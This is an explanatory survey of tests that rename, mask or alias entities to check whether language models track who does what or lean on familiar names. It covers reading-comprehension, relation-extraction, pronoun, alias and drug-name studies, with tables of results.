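# Do language models track who does what, or rely on familiar names? Tests that rename, mask and relabel entities

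## Names, roles and what a substitution test measures

A substitution test measures whether a language model still answers correctly after the people, places or things in a text are renamed. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it may answer a question about a story either by following the story or by using what it has learned about the names. Both methods often give the same answer on ordinary text, and renaming is a way to distinguish them.

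An entity is a person, place, organisation or thing that a text refers to, and its surface form is the string of characters that names it. An entity's role is the part it plays in an event or problem, such as giver, victim or liar. Role tracking means using what the text says to keep straight which entity has which role. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes role tracking from sensitivity to grammar. "Emily lent Daniel a novel" and "Daniel borrowed a novel from Emily" describe the same roles with different grammar. "Daniel lent Emily a novel" has the same grammar as the first sentence but reverses the roles.

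### One story under six sets of names

Here is a two-sentence story: "Emily lent Daniel a novel on Monday. He gave it back on Friday." The question is who had the novel on Wednesday, and the answer is Daniel. The table below renames both characters, starting with names that resemble the originals.

| Substitute | First sentence | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another common name | Sarah lent Thomas a novel | Facts and memories tied to the old names | Associations of the new names |
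| A name from another culture | Lakshmi lent Arjun a novel | The original cultural setting | A different setting, and often a rarer string |
| An invented name | Velmira lent Dorvan a novel | Any real bearer of the name, and most clues to gender | Novelty |
| A random string | Xqvrt lent Uqlcs a novel | The look of a name | Odd spelling that may resemble code or a typing error |
| A placeholder | PERSON-1 lent PERSON-2 a novel | Everything except type and identity | An explicit type label and a number |
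| A role description | The lender lent the borrower a novel | The name itself | The role, spelled out |

In *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) made the mildest kind of substitution, exchanging characters' names in film subtitles. They caution that a single swap changes spelling, gender cues, culture, frequency and familiarity at once.

A less visible effect of replacing a name is that the number of tokens can change. Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed list. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) note that Emily can be one token, while Emilee becomes "Emi" and "lee". They ran almost half a million first names from Florida's voter register through twelve tokenizers, and only 4,052 were single tokens in all twelve. Among the more frequent names, 47.2% of those associated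 with non-Hispanic white voters were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with non-Hispanic Black voters. Replacing a name with one from another culture therefore often replaces one token with several, whether or not the experimenter intended it.

Rare names, invented names and random strings are out-of-distribution names, meaning that they appeared seldom or never in a model's training data. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) compared three sources of new names for the quiz dataset TriviaQA: the dataset itself, databases of real names, and a generator of random letters. The share of name tokens that never occurred in entities in the training passages was 2% for the dataset's own names, 83% for the database names and 100% for the random strings.

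Placeholders differ in how much of an entity's identity they preserve. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares five treatments of the same texts. Pseudonymisation gives each entity its own consistent substitute, so London becomes "<LOC>-1" throughout and Berlin becomes "<LOC>-2". Generalisation turns London into "[CITY]", masking turns it into "Lo****", randomisation into "Xj92Lp", and redaction into "[REDACTED]". In a story with two people, redaction produces "[REDACTED] lent [REDACTED] a novel", and a reader can't tell from that sentence who had the book. Deußer and colleagues found that models performed much better with treatments that keep entities distinct than with redaction.

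The role description is on the list for the opposite reason. The labels "the lender" and "the borrower" state each person's role, so the model only needs to know what those words mean to answer the question about Wednesday. A rise in accuracy at this step would suggest that the model understood lending but had lost track of which name had which role.

### The invariance under test

Let x be a text with its question, and let f(x) be the model's answer. Let p be a consistent renaming: it gives each old name one new name, gives different entities different names, and leaves all other words alone. Where the answer contains a name, a model that tracks roles should satisfy

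f(p(x)) = p(f(x)).

Renaming the story and then asking should give the same result as asking first and then renaming the answer. If p turns Emily into Sarah and Daniel into Thomas, "Daniel" should become "Thomas". Where the answer contains no name, the condition shrinks to

f(p(x)) = f(x).

The loan lasted four days, whoever the parties were.

Logicians have long had an exact version of this rule. Two formulas are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their bound variables, which are the variables a formula introduces for internal use. In the lambda calculus, a formal language for functions, λx.x + 1 and λy.y + 1 both denote the function that adds one. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) divide a vocabulary into interchangeable symbols and symbols with a fixed meaning. An alpha-renaming permutes the interchangeable symbols and leaves the rest unchanged. They prove that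 the equation for answers with names holds in this setting for a transformer (the standard design of a language model) that they altered for the purpose.

Renaming preserves meaning only if the new name isn't already in use, and this applies to stories as well as programs. OpenDSA's *Complete Catalog*, a university textbook, describes a bound variable as a placeholder whose name doesn't matter as long as the programmer uses it consistently. Its example is a function of t that returns 2 + t − y × t. Renaming t to "time" leaves the function unchanged, but renaming it to y gives 2 + y − y × y, a different function, because y already stood for something else. Renaming Daniel to Emily changes the story in the same way, because the story already has an Emily.

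How far the analogy applies to ordinary language depends on which words count as interchangeable. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) takes the extreme case, a model that gives a text the same probability under every relabelling of the whole vocabulary, so that "aab" and "bba" are equally likely. The paper calls this far too strong for most practical uses, since such a model starts each text with no information about what any word means. Earlier work on translating commands into actions allowed only chosen words to be swapped. *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance* (2024) points out that a word-by-word rule cannot swap "and" with "after", because "after" reverses the order of the actions. Likewise, a substitution in the story may change "Emily" but not "lent".

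Proper names are like variables in that anyone can have them, but like ordinary words in that readers learn things from them. A substitution test relies on the assumption that changing the names in a particular task leaves the correct answer the same, and the experimenter has to design the task so that this is true.

### Conditions of a fair test

A renaming test has to change every mention of a character, including nicknames, titles and possessives, in the story, the question, the answer key and any worked examples in the prompt. If "Emily" becomes "Sarah" but "Em" stays, the story gains an extra character. For *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) renamed the characters in questions about veiled insults in *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama. They wrote two complete name maps, replaced aliases and titles along with names, and checked that each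 renaming could be reversed. They also removed 17 items that remained unresolved or depended on a name, leaving 508.

A renaming program has to leave alone words that only look like names. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that renamed the variable "a" to "coefalpha" and also replaced the article "a", producing "coefalpha randomly chosen point". Models often repaired the sentence without comment and went back to the original variable names. Renaming people automatically can also introduce errors. Yan and colleagues checked 30 TriviaQA items by hand for each kind of entity and judged the substitution step correct in 86.7% of the items about people. At that error rate, faulty items may explain part of a drop of a few points.

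Two entities must never receive the same name, and a new name must not already belong to another entity in the text. The mathematics study uses an automatic check to reject substitutions that break either rule.

The task must not depend on facts that only the name supplies. For example, a question about which country London is in can't be answered once London is renamed LOC-1. Pronouns cause subtler problems. Suppose the story continued, "She had wanted it by Thursday." "She" is clearly Emily if the other character is Daniel, but a reader can only guess between PERSON-1 and PERSON-2, so a model that guesses wrong has not missed anything in the text. Yan and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting first names into male, female and neutral lists and replacing each name with one from the same list.

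The scoring must also still work after the names change. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to turn English descriptions of software systems into specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system may behave. The benchmark's checker looks up each required property by its exact name, but in 78 of 111 tasks the description left out at least one required name. A model could sometimes guess a conventional name such as "TypeOK", but it could not guess "Octvcq", which replaced it after renaming. Most of the apparent effect of renaming came from the scoring. On the 90 tasks that could be graded both ways, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10.4 points under the original checker and 3.1 points under one that ignored names and compared behaviour.

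### Five explanations of a drop

Once the test itself is sound, a fall in accuracy still has at least five possible explanations, and they often act together.

Renaming may disrupt memorised recall, in which a model answers from a remembered text or test item instead of the text supplied. Many benchmarks are public, and the original names can cue a stored answer. To isolate this effect, an experimenter has to know what the model has seen. Bisharat and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different halves of their tasks, so that each task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gave the reference solution a higher probability when it had seen the task, and renaming removed about half of that increase. The effect on the number of correct specifications was too small to measure with confidence. Evidently, a model can remember a text, and renaming can weaken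 the effect of that memory, even when the memory determines few of its answers.

A lower score after renaming may instead mean that the model could no longer use helpful knowledge. Yan and colleagues distinguish knowledge of an entity, such as the fact that Michelle Obama is married to Barack Obama, from clues in the form of a name, such as the person's probable gender. A model can use either without having seen the test. Similarly, a lawyer who reads a contract with the company names blacked out has less information but can still understand contracts. In the study of the television drama, Qwen3.8-Max scored 9.7 points lower after renaming. Because the show is famous, renaming may have kept the model from using its knowledge of who schemes against whom or its memory of particular scenes, and the average doesn't show which.

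A third possibility is that models have difficulty with the new strings themselves. A name split into more tokens gives a model more pieces to copy and keep together, and *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) finds that models systematically assign lower probability to a string when the tokenizer splits it into several pieces. This can directly affect results when the name is the answer. The ALIAS experiment gives a fairly clean estimate of the difficulty because it includes tasks the model never saw, where memory of the task cannot explain a loss. On those tasks, graded by behaviour, random names lowered the Qwen model's score by 4.9 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 1.3 points, though Gemma's loss could be zero. Random names also use more tokens, so answers more often ran into the length limit. Truncation does not explain the Qwen model's loss, however, because the loss was 9.8 points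 on the tasks where no answer was cut off.

New names can also bring misleading associations. A model may draw the wrong inference about a thief renamed Sherlock Holmes, or about a height variable renamed "width" in a mathematics problem. Removing names can therefore help. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and all five models that Deußer and colleagues tested did as well or better on it after pseudonymisation. They suggest that the placeholders removed misleading associations, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

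Only the last explanation, failed role tracking, is a failure of role reasoning. The model identifies the characters correctly but mixes up their roles, so it reports that Sarah had the novel on Wednesday. A useful control swaps the two original names, so that Daniel lends and Emily borrows, and adjusts the pronoun. The names are then exactly as familiar as before and use the same tokens. A model that still answers "Daniel" has probably linked the answer to the name. The control works less well for well-known texts, because the swap contradicts what the model has memorized.

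### Counting items in pairs

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after renaming. It gets 80 right before and 76 right after.

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 68 | 12 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 12 |

The average fell by only 4 points, but the result changed on 20 items, and 68 of the 80 originally correct answers (85%) stayed correct. A model with 4 losses and no gains would have the same average but should be described differently.

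Studies of other harmless changes show that such cancelling is common. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long runs of meaningless pseudo-words before exam questions. The average score of gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, did not change. But accuracy on individual questions shifted up or down by 4.3 points on average, and it fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rephrasing questions also makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, changes that the total score doesn't show.

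Some of these answers might have changed even if the prompt had not. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two runs on identical text will disagree on about 18 of them (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 100). Chance might therefore explain almost all of the 20 changed items in the table. Zhang and colleagues estimate a noise floor, the amount of change that repeated runs of the original prompt would produce alone, and subtract it. The figures for gpt-4.1 already exclude this noise.

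The balance between losses and gains also helps show whether renaming had an effect. If it had none, a changed item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and 20 changes would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time. In the ALIAS experiment, under the original checker, 18 tasks went from passing to failing and 2 went the other way. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. This establishes that renaming had an effect, but not how. Most of the effect turned out to come from the checker requiring exact names.

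Some studies count only the items that a model answers correctly in the original version and incorrectly in the altered one. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) calls these flips. It reports flip rates between 18.2% and 27.3% for changed names in school mathematics problems, on three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without a count of the items that changed from incorrect to correct, a reader cannot tell how much of this is a net loss of accuracy and how much is answers changing in both directions.

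Results from one set of new names are also weak evidence, because the measured loss can differ between sets. Kang and colleagues wrote two name maps. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 61.8% to 56.7% with one, a loss of 5.1 points, and to 59.8% with the other, a loss of 2.0 points.

### Training, written reasoning and activations

A substitution test can detect reliance on names that a model learned in either pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection, which gives it most of its knowledge about names. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Yan and colleagues studied three models that were pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned on each question-answering dataset, so the models could also learn to use a name that was often the answer in that dataset as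 a shortcut.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which lets them restate who did what and may help or hinder them. On the drama questions with the original names, DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 58.4% with reasoning off to 68.4% at its highest reasoning setting, while Qwen3.8-Max scored 63.4% with reasoning off and 62.3% at its highest. A comparison of original and renamed texts should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both.

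Some researchers study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model has linked "Thomas" to the role of borrower, a link researchers call a binding, the activations should contain some trace of it. Finding a trace does not prove that the model uses it, so stronger experiments change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

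In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two versions of a text, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and lets the second run finish. Han and colleagues did this with 60 mathematics items per model on which a new name or a reformatted number had produced a wrong answer. Where the two texts differed, they inserted activations from the original problem, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 items for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. A success indicates that the fault passed through the patched activations. A failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may be spread over several layers, and patching one would leave the others unchanged.

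Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations instead of copying them from a matching run. Han and colleagues computed this direction as the average difference between activations on original and altered problems. Adding it corrected 12.2% of the failures in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B. A single averaged direction evidently corrects few of these errors, even in the model where patching worked best.

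## Reading comprehension with renamed people and places

In a reading comprehension test, a model uses a given passage to answer a question. Researchers have hidden or changed names in such tests since at least 2015. The models below all predate 2025, so they are at least a year older than the 2026 tests on stories with renamed characters.

### Shuffled markers in news articles

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) produced roughly a million questions without having to write them. They collected about 313,000 articles from the websites of CNN and the *Daily Mail*, both of which summarised their articles in bullet points. They made each question by deleting one entity from a bullet point, and the model had to find the missing entity in the article.

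Real names would have let a model answer many of these questions without reading the article. One headline was "Could Saccharin help beat X?" A program that uses only common word sequences from the *Daily Mail* will guess "cancer", regardless of the article's content. Anyone who had followed the news could name the BBC producer who declined to press charges against the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson.

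Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every entity with a numbered marker. A program grouped mentions of the same entity, so that "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" both became ent212. The researchers reshuffled the numbers each time a model loaded an article. Otherwise, Clarkson could have been ent212 in every article, and a model could have learned facts about ent212 just as it learns facts about a name.

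Their best model on the CNN questions answered 63.8% correctly, compared with 33.2% for always choosing the article's most frequent entity. They wrote that performance on the new data "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, found that much simpler skills were enough to answer most of the CNN questions. They built a program that scored each entity on eight kinds of feature, such as how often it appeared and whether the words beside it matched the words beside the blank. It answered 67.9% of the CNN questions correctly, more than any model in the original study. They also examined 100 questions by hand. In 54 of them, a single passage repeated or paraphrased the question, and in another 19 the text gave a partial clue. Only 2 required the reader to combine several sentences.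 The other 25 were unanswerable or too hard even for people.

The anonymisation caused some of this difficulty. In one example that Hermann and colleagues analysed, "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" had different markers, and the model lost the point for choosing the wrong one. Markers also hide what kind of place a name refers to, so both a city and its province fitted a question about a car bomb "in X".

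The simple program also shows a limit of renaming tests. None of its features depends on which marker an entity has, so a consistent renaming can't change its answers. It would pass a renaming test even though it works mostly by matching nearby words. Role tracking should keep answers stable under renaming, but other methods can too.

Neither study asked the same questions with and without names, so neither measured how much models relied on them. *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) nevertheless cites Chen and colleagues for the view that anonymisation was less effective than expected. A later dataset, Who-did-What, went back to real names. Its makers took each question from a second article about the same events instead of from a summary, according to *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (2016).

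### Renaming the answer

Five years later, Yan and colleagues made the missing comparison by leaving the training data alone and changing names only in the test data. A program first finds the answers that name a person, an organisation or a place. It then marks the replaceable parts of each name, such as a male first name, a surname or a city, draws substitutes of the same kind, and changes the name throughout the passage, the question and the answer key. The other entities keep their names.

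The researchers took substitute names from the three sources described earlier and tested the models BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on five datasets. For each condition, they drew new names five times and averaged the results. The table shows BERT's exact-match scores, the percentage of questions on which it selected exactly the right words.

| Dataset | Original names | Names from the test set | Database names | Random strings |
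|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

Replacing names with random strings lowered BERT's score by 4.3 points on SQuAD and 48.0 on TriviaQA. The renaming program made too few mistakes to explain a drop as large as the one on TriviaQA.

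Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to how the datasets were made. For the first three in the table, people marked the answer in a passage, so the passage usually contained the evidence for it. For SearchQA and TriviaQA, a program paired each question with web text that happened to contain the answer. Such a text might mention the novelist Jack Higgins without giving any reason to choose him. A model trained on many such pairs learns to pick Higgins whenever the question asks for a British author, because that gets the answer right when the text offers no evidence for it.

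This is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not vary the evidence while holding everything else constant. Missing evidence may also account for part of the first 14.4 points that BERT lost on TriviaQA, because even a person couldn't find Higgins under a new name if the passage never said why he was the answer. It can't account for the further 33.6 points BERT lost when the new names were random strings instead of names from the test set, since the passages contain the same evidence in both versions. BERT's score on SQuAD shows that random strings aren't especially difficult in themselves. Training on TriviaQA had most likely taught BERT to look for a familiar name of the right kind, so it did worse when the answer was a random string.

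The errors fit this account. Yan and colleagues separated answers that shared no word with the correct one (wrong-entity errors) from those that included too many or too few words (boundary errors). On TriviaQA, wrong-entity errors rose from 69.0% of all errors with the original names to 86.8% with random strings. Given the scores in the table, BERT chose the wrong entity on about 18% of all questions before renaming and 65% after, while boundary errors rose only from about 8% to 10%. BERT could evidently still copy an unfamiliar name, but it often chose the wrong one.

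Renaming places lowered scores the most. When places were given database names, BERT's score on TriviaQA fell from 76.4 to 40.1, compared with 73.6 to 54.6 for people and 73.8 to 57.0 for organisations. Even on HotpotQA, where renaming people lowered the score by only 2.3 points, renaming places lowered it by 11.9. This may be because training on TriviaQA exposes a model to about 12,000 different place names but 54,000 names of people, so it has less opportunity to learn that a place can have almost any name. The researchers also trained a separate program to recognise names in SQuAD. It identified 84.4% of the original place names but only 43.2% of the database ones, many of which it presumably no longer classified as places.

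Another possible reason is that places are harder to rename without contradicting the rest of the text. If a test changes Paris to Boston but leaves France unchanged, the passage conflicts with facts the model learned in training. A person's name is usually tied to fewer such facts.

The three models differed mainly in how far their scores fell with unfamiliar strings. On TriviaQA, both RoBERTa and SpanBERT lost 10.8 points when the new names came from the test set. When random strings replaced those names, RoBERTa lost another 32.2 points but SpanBERT only 16.4. SpanBERT is pretrained to restore hidden runs of neighbouring words, and the researchers extended this idea by hiding whole entities. Model size made little difference, since the larger version of BERT scored 76.3 with the original names and 27.9 with random strings.

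### Names from other countries

The database names for people came from American records, so Yan and colleagues also tried names from elsewhere, written in the Latin alphabet. On the TriviaQA questions about people, BERT scored 54.6 with American names, 56.1 with French, 51.9 with Indian, 48.8 with Arabic and 44.8 with Chinese names. The gap between American and Chinese names was 9.8 points for BERT but 3.9 for SpanBERT. Among American first names, neither popularity nor a clear association with one gender made a noticeable difference.

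In *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Siro and Ajayi (2023) built AfriSQuAD2 by putting African names into SQuAD2.0, a version of SQuAD in which about half of the test questions have no answer in the passage. They replaced all the people, countries, cities, nationalities, other locations and organisations in a passage, not only the answer. The exact-match score fell from 88.1 to 84.1 for the DeBERTa-large model, from 85.1 to 81.6 for RoBERTa-large and from 80.8 to 79.3 for BERT-large. In their results, the large version of each model lost slightly more than the smaller one, although Siro and Ajayi write that large models suffer less than small ones.

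With the new names, BERT-large's score fell by 7.9 points, from 79.4 to 71.5, on questions with an answer, but rose from 82.3 to 87.1 on questions without one. Apparently the new names made BERT more inclined to reply that the passage held no answer, which is correct for half of the questions. The gain offset much of the loss, so the average fell by only 1.5 points, which makes BERT-large seem the most robust of the three.

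AfriSQuAD2 also shows the problem with renaming connected entities separately. In SQuAD2.0, the Normans gave their name to Normandy, a region in France. After the substitution, the Aremu give their name to Nairobi, a region in Nigeria. A reader can still answer a question about who gave their name to what, but the two names no longer resemble each other, and Nairobi is actually in Kenya. Such conflicts may cause some of the loss, wherever the new names come from.

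### Relations between two entities

Relation extraction tests role tracking more directly. A model reads a sentence with two marked entities and chooses the relation between them from a fixed list, which includes "no relation". Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) report in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* that the test set of TACRED, a widely used dataset for this task, has 15,509 items but only 420 different names in the first position. When they removed every word except the names, a model called LUKE chose the correct label for more than 70% of items.

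ENTRE replaces the names of people with those of other people, and the names of organisations with those of other organisations, drawing on more than 900,000 names from Wikipedia. The model LUKE's F1 score, which combines the share of its reported relations that are correct with the share of true relations it finds, fell from 72.7 to 45.0. A second model, IRE, fell from 74.6 to 49.3. One sentence describes Assaf Ramon as the son of Ilan Ramon, and LUKE identified the relation. When ENTRE renamed the two men Aaron Morgan and Ángel Guillermo Heredia Hernández, LUKE predicted "no relation", although the sentence still contained "the son of". LUKE may have relied on the shared surname, which the renaming removed.

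These scores describe a worst case, however, because ENTRE keeps drawing new names for every item that the model still answers correctly, up to 200 times. If each replacement independently had a 1% chance of causing an error, the model would be expected to fail about 87% of items within 200 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, also replaced entities with others of the same type, but without this repeated search, so their results give a better idea of the typical loss. BERT's F1 score fell from 67.5 to 57.8 on TACRED and from 86.2 to 78.4 on Wiki80, another relation dataset. They checked 200 of their altered sentences by hand, including some with other changes, and found that only two now had the wrong label. The models differ, so the search may not explain the whole difference between a loss of about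 10 points and one of 28. But even the smaller loss is substantial for a task in which the sentence is supposed to determine the answer.

### Pronoun problems for models and people

None of these experiments measured whether renaming also makes the task harder for people. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, using 285 pronoun problems called Winograd schemas. Each has two candidates for a pronoun, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," where the reader has to work out that "he" is Sid. Most come in pairs that differ in a word or phrase, which reverses the answer.

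The researchers altered the problems in seven ways, including changing tense, number and gender. In one alteration, they gave each named person a new name of the same gender (Sid and Mark became John and Jad, for example) and replaced other candidates with synonyms. Three online workers answered each problem, and the researchers used the majority answer as the human answer.

| | Original accuracy (%) | After new names or synonyms (%) | Answers that stayed the same (%) |
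|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| BERT | 61.8 | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| RoBERTa | 69.8 | 57.5 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 88.4 | 89.1 | 96.1 |

The change hardly affected people's accuracy, and BERT's fell only slightly. But BERT changed its answer on almost a third of the problems, and the answers it newly got right largely offset those it newly got wrong. The results don't separate the effect of new names from that of synonyms. Changing the characters' gender comes closer to a pure test of names, although it was possible on only 155 problems. On those, RoBERTa scored 53.5%, close to guessing, while people scored 92.3%.

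A preference for particular candidates explains some of the models' instability. In one pair of problems, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her, either because "she" always has good luck or because "she" always wears a red turban. BERT strongly favored Alice in both. The scoring method may have contributed to this. Abdou and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each candidate and took the one whose tokens the model gave a higher probability as its answer, so a name could be chosen just because it was common.

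RoBERTa became as stable as people after fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a collection of about 40,000 similar problems. Abdou and colleagues scored the fine-tuned model differently, which may account for some of the improvement.

### First names that evoke famous people

A language model can associate a first name with a particular person even when the text is about someone else. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave GPT-2 XL, an early text generator, the words "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". The model assigned "Trump" a 34.1% chance of coming next. After an opening that mentioned a CNN report, the chance was 99.0%.

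To test whether such associations affect answers, the researchers wrote 26 short question templates with slots for two people. One template describes a person who is good with technology and another who avoids it, then asks which is more likely to use a personal server for email. They filled the slots with two names of the same gender, then swapped the names and counted how often the model's choice of role changed.

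After fine-tuning on SQuAD, RoBERTa-large changed its choice in 9.8% of cases. Hillary was the most disruptive name, at 34.6%, presumably because of associations such as the controversy over Hillary Clinton's email server. When the same pretrained model was fine-tuned on WinoGrande instead, it changed its choice in only 2.5% of cases, and its accuracy on the templates was higher, at 90.5% compared with 82.2%.

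Shwartz and colleagues suggest that WinoGrande helps because it contains many ordinary names that could belong to anyone. A model training on it gains little from knowing about a famous Hillary, because the sentence determines who did what. SQuAD offers less of this practice, although BERT trained on SQuAD did well when Yan and colleagues renamed the answers. The same pretrained model can therefore look robust or fragile under renaming, depending on whether its later training rewarded reading the text or recognising the names.

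## Different names for the same entity

Farrokh Bulsara and Freddie Mercury were the same person. An alias test replaces one such name with the other and checks whether a model's answer stays the same. Consistent renaming instead turns the character into someone new, and the text should contain everything the model needs.

Suppose a story begins, "Farrokh Bulsara lent Daniel a novel on Monday. Daniel gave it back on Friday." A reader who has never heard of Bulsara can work out who had the novel on Wednesday. But the reader has to know that Farrokh Bulsara and Freddie Mercury are the same man to say which rock singer lent the novel, or to follow a later sentence that calls the lender Freddie Mercury.

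If q(a) is a question that uses the name a, and b is another name for the same entity, an alias test requires

f(q(a)) = f(q(b)).

Unlike in a renaming test, the answer doesn't need translating, but the model must either know that a and b are the same entity or have learned the relevant fact separately under each name. A model may therefore answer wrongly under b without confusing who did what, either because it doesn't know whom b refers to or because it knows but fails to connect the name to the fact.

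### One fact under several names

Wikipedia redirects readers who look up "NYT" to the article about *The New York Times*. Many redirects carry a label that explains the connection, such as "from initialisms". In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used these labels to build RedirectQA, a set of 14,672 facts about entities with 15,888 alternative names. They kept 33 kinds of redirect that mark a real variant of a name and left out others, such as book titles that lead to the author's page. They also removed alternative names that matched the name of another entity.

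The questions come without a passage, so a model has to answer from memory. Pythia-12B, an open model, answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. It also answered "actor" for a misspelling of the baseball player Stan Coveleski's name, so "actor" may be its usual guess for a name it doesn't recognise.

The researchers tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o-mini. In every class of model, changing an entity's name turned right answers wrong or wrong answers right. Spelling variants, such as a missing accent or full stop, changed the fewest answers. Aliases and abbreviations changed the most, and common errors generally fell in between. Initialisms were especially hard, while longer versions of a name were easier, possibly because they contain more clues.

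Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025) report exact figures for Pythia-12B on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset in *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*. The last column of the table shows how often the model still answered correctly with the other name, counting only the questions it answered correctly with the main name.

| Kind of other name | Pairs | Right with main name (%) | Right with other name (%) | Right answers that stayed right (%) |
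|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases and abbreviations | 4,731 | 23.6 | 20.7 | 68.6 |
| Spelling variants | 7,104 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 84.2 |
| Common errors | 705 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 71.3 |

The model lost almost a third of its right answers when the new name was an alias or abbreviation, and less than a sixth when it was a spelling variant. Average accuracy still fell by about three points in both groups. The drops were similar partly because the model had fewer right answers in the alias group to begin with, and partly because 215 answers that changed from wrong to right offset many of the 351 that changed from right to wrong.

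The comparison doesn't separate knowledge from lucky guesses. Some gains may come from knowledge that the model can retrieve only through a less official name. Pythia-12B answered baseball when asked for José García Castro's sport but correctly answered soccer for Pepillo II, the same man. Other gains may be luck, since questions about sports and occupations have a few very common answers, and a model that guesses separately for each name will sometimes be right.

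Nishida and colleagues also examined whether models store facts separately under each name. For the ten models with public training data, they counted how often each entity appeared in that data under any name, and how often each name appeared. If storage were entirely separate, only the frequency of the name in the question should matter. When questions used alternative names, Pythia-12B's accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.146 with the entity's total frequency, controlling for the name's frequency, and 0.064 with the name's frequency, controlling for the entity's total. Training on text that uses one name for an entity therefore seems to help a little with questions that use another. Both correlations are weak, however, and for the largest of the OLMo 2 models the name's own frequency mattered more (0.114 compared with 0.065).

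Pythia-12B did poorly when the researchers asked it directly whether two names meant the same thing, as in "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It accepted 33.4% of the true pairs and rejected 71.1% of the false ones, averaging 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. It accepted only 30.5% of true spelling variants, although a change of spelling seldom altered its answers to factual questions. The spelling test was hard, because some of the false pairs differed from true ones by a single random letter. Even so, a model can evidently answer questions the same way for two spellings without confirming, if asked, that they name the same thing.

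### Brand names, generic names and endings

Most drugs have a generic name and at least one brand name, and patients and doctors don't always use the same one. *Language Models Are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) swapped brand and generic names in medical test questions and found that models scored lower after the swap. The models it tested are now at least two years old.

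A drug's two names may also differ in how much they reveal about it. The ending "-olol" marks atenolol as a beta blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart. A model that answers a question about atenolol correctly may know the drug or may only have recognised the ending. Using the brand name, Tenormin, instead removes that clue.

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a study of this shortcut in Olmo 3, an open model. For 51–59% of the drugs tested, the model's answers showed little sign of knowledge about the particular drug. For another 12–18%, the answers appeared to come from part of the name. For the rest, at most 37%, the model may have relied on knowledge of the drug itself.

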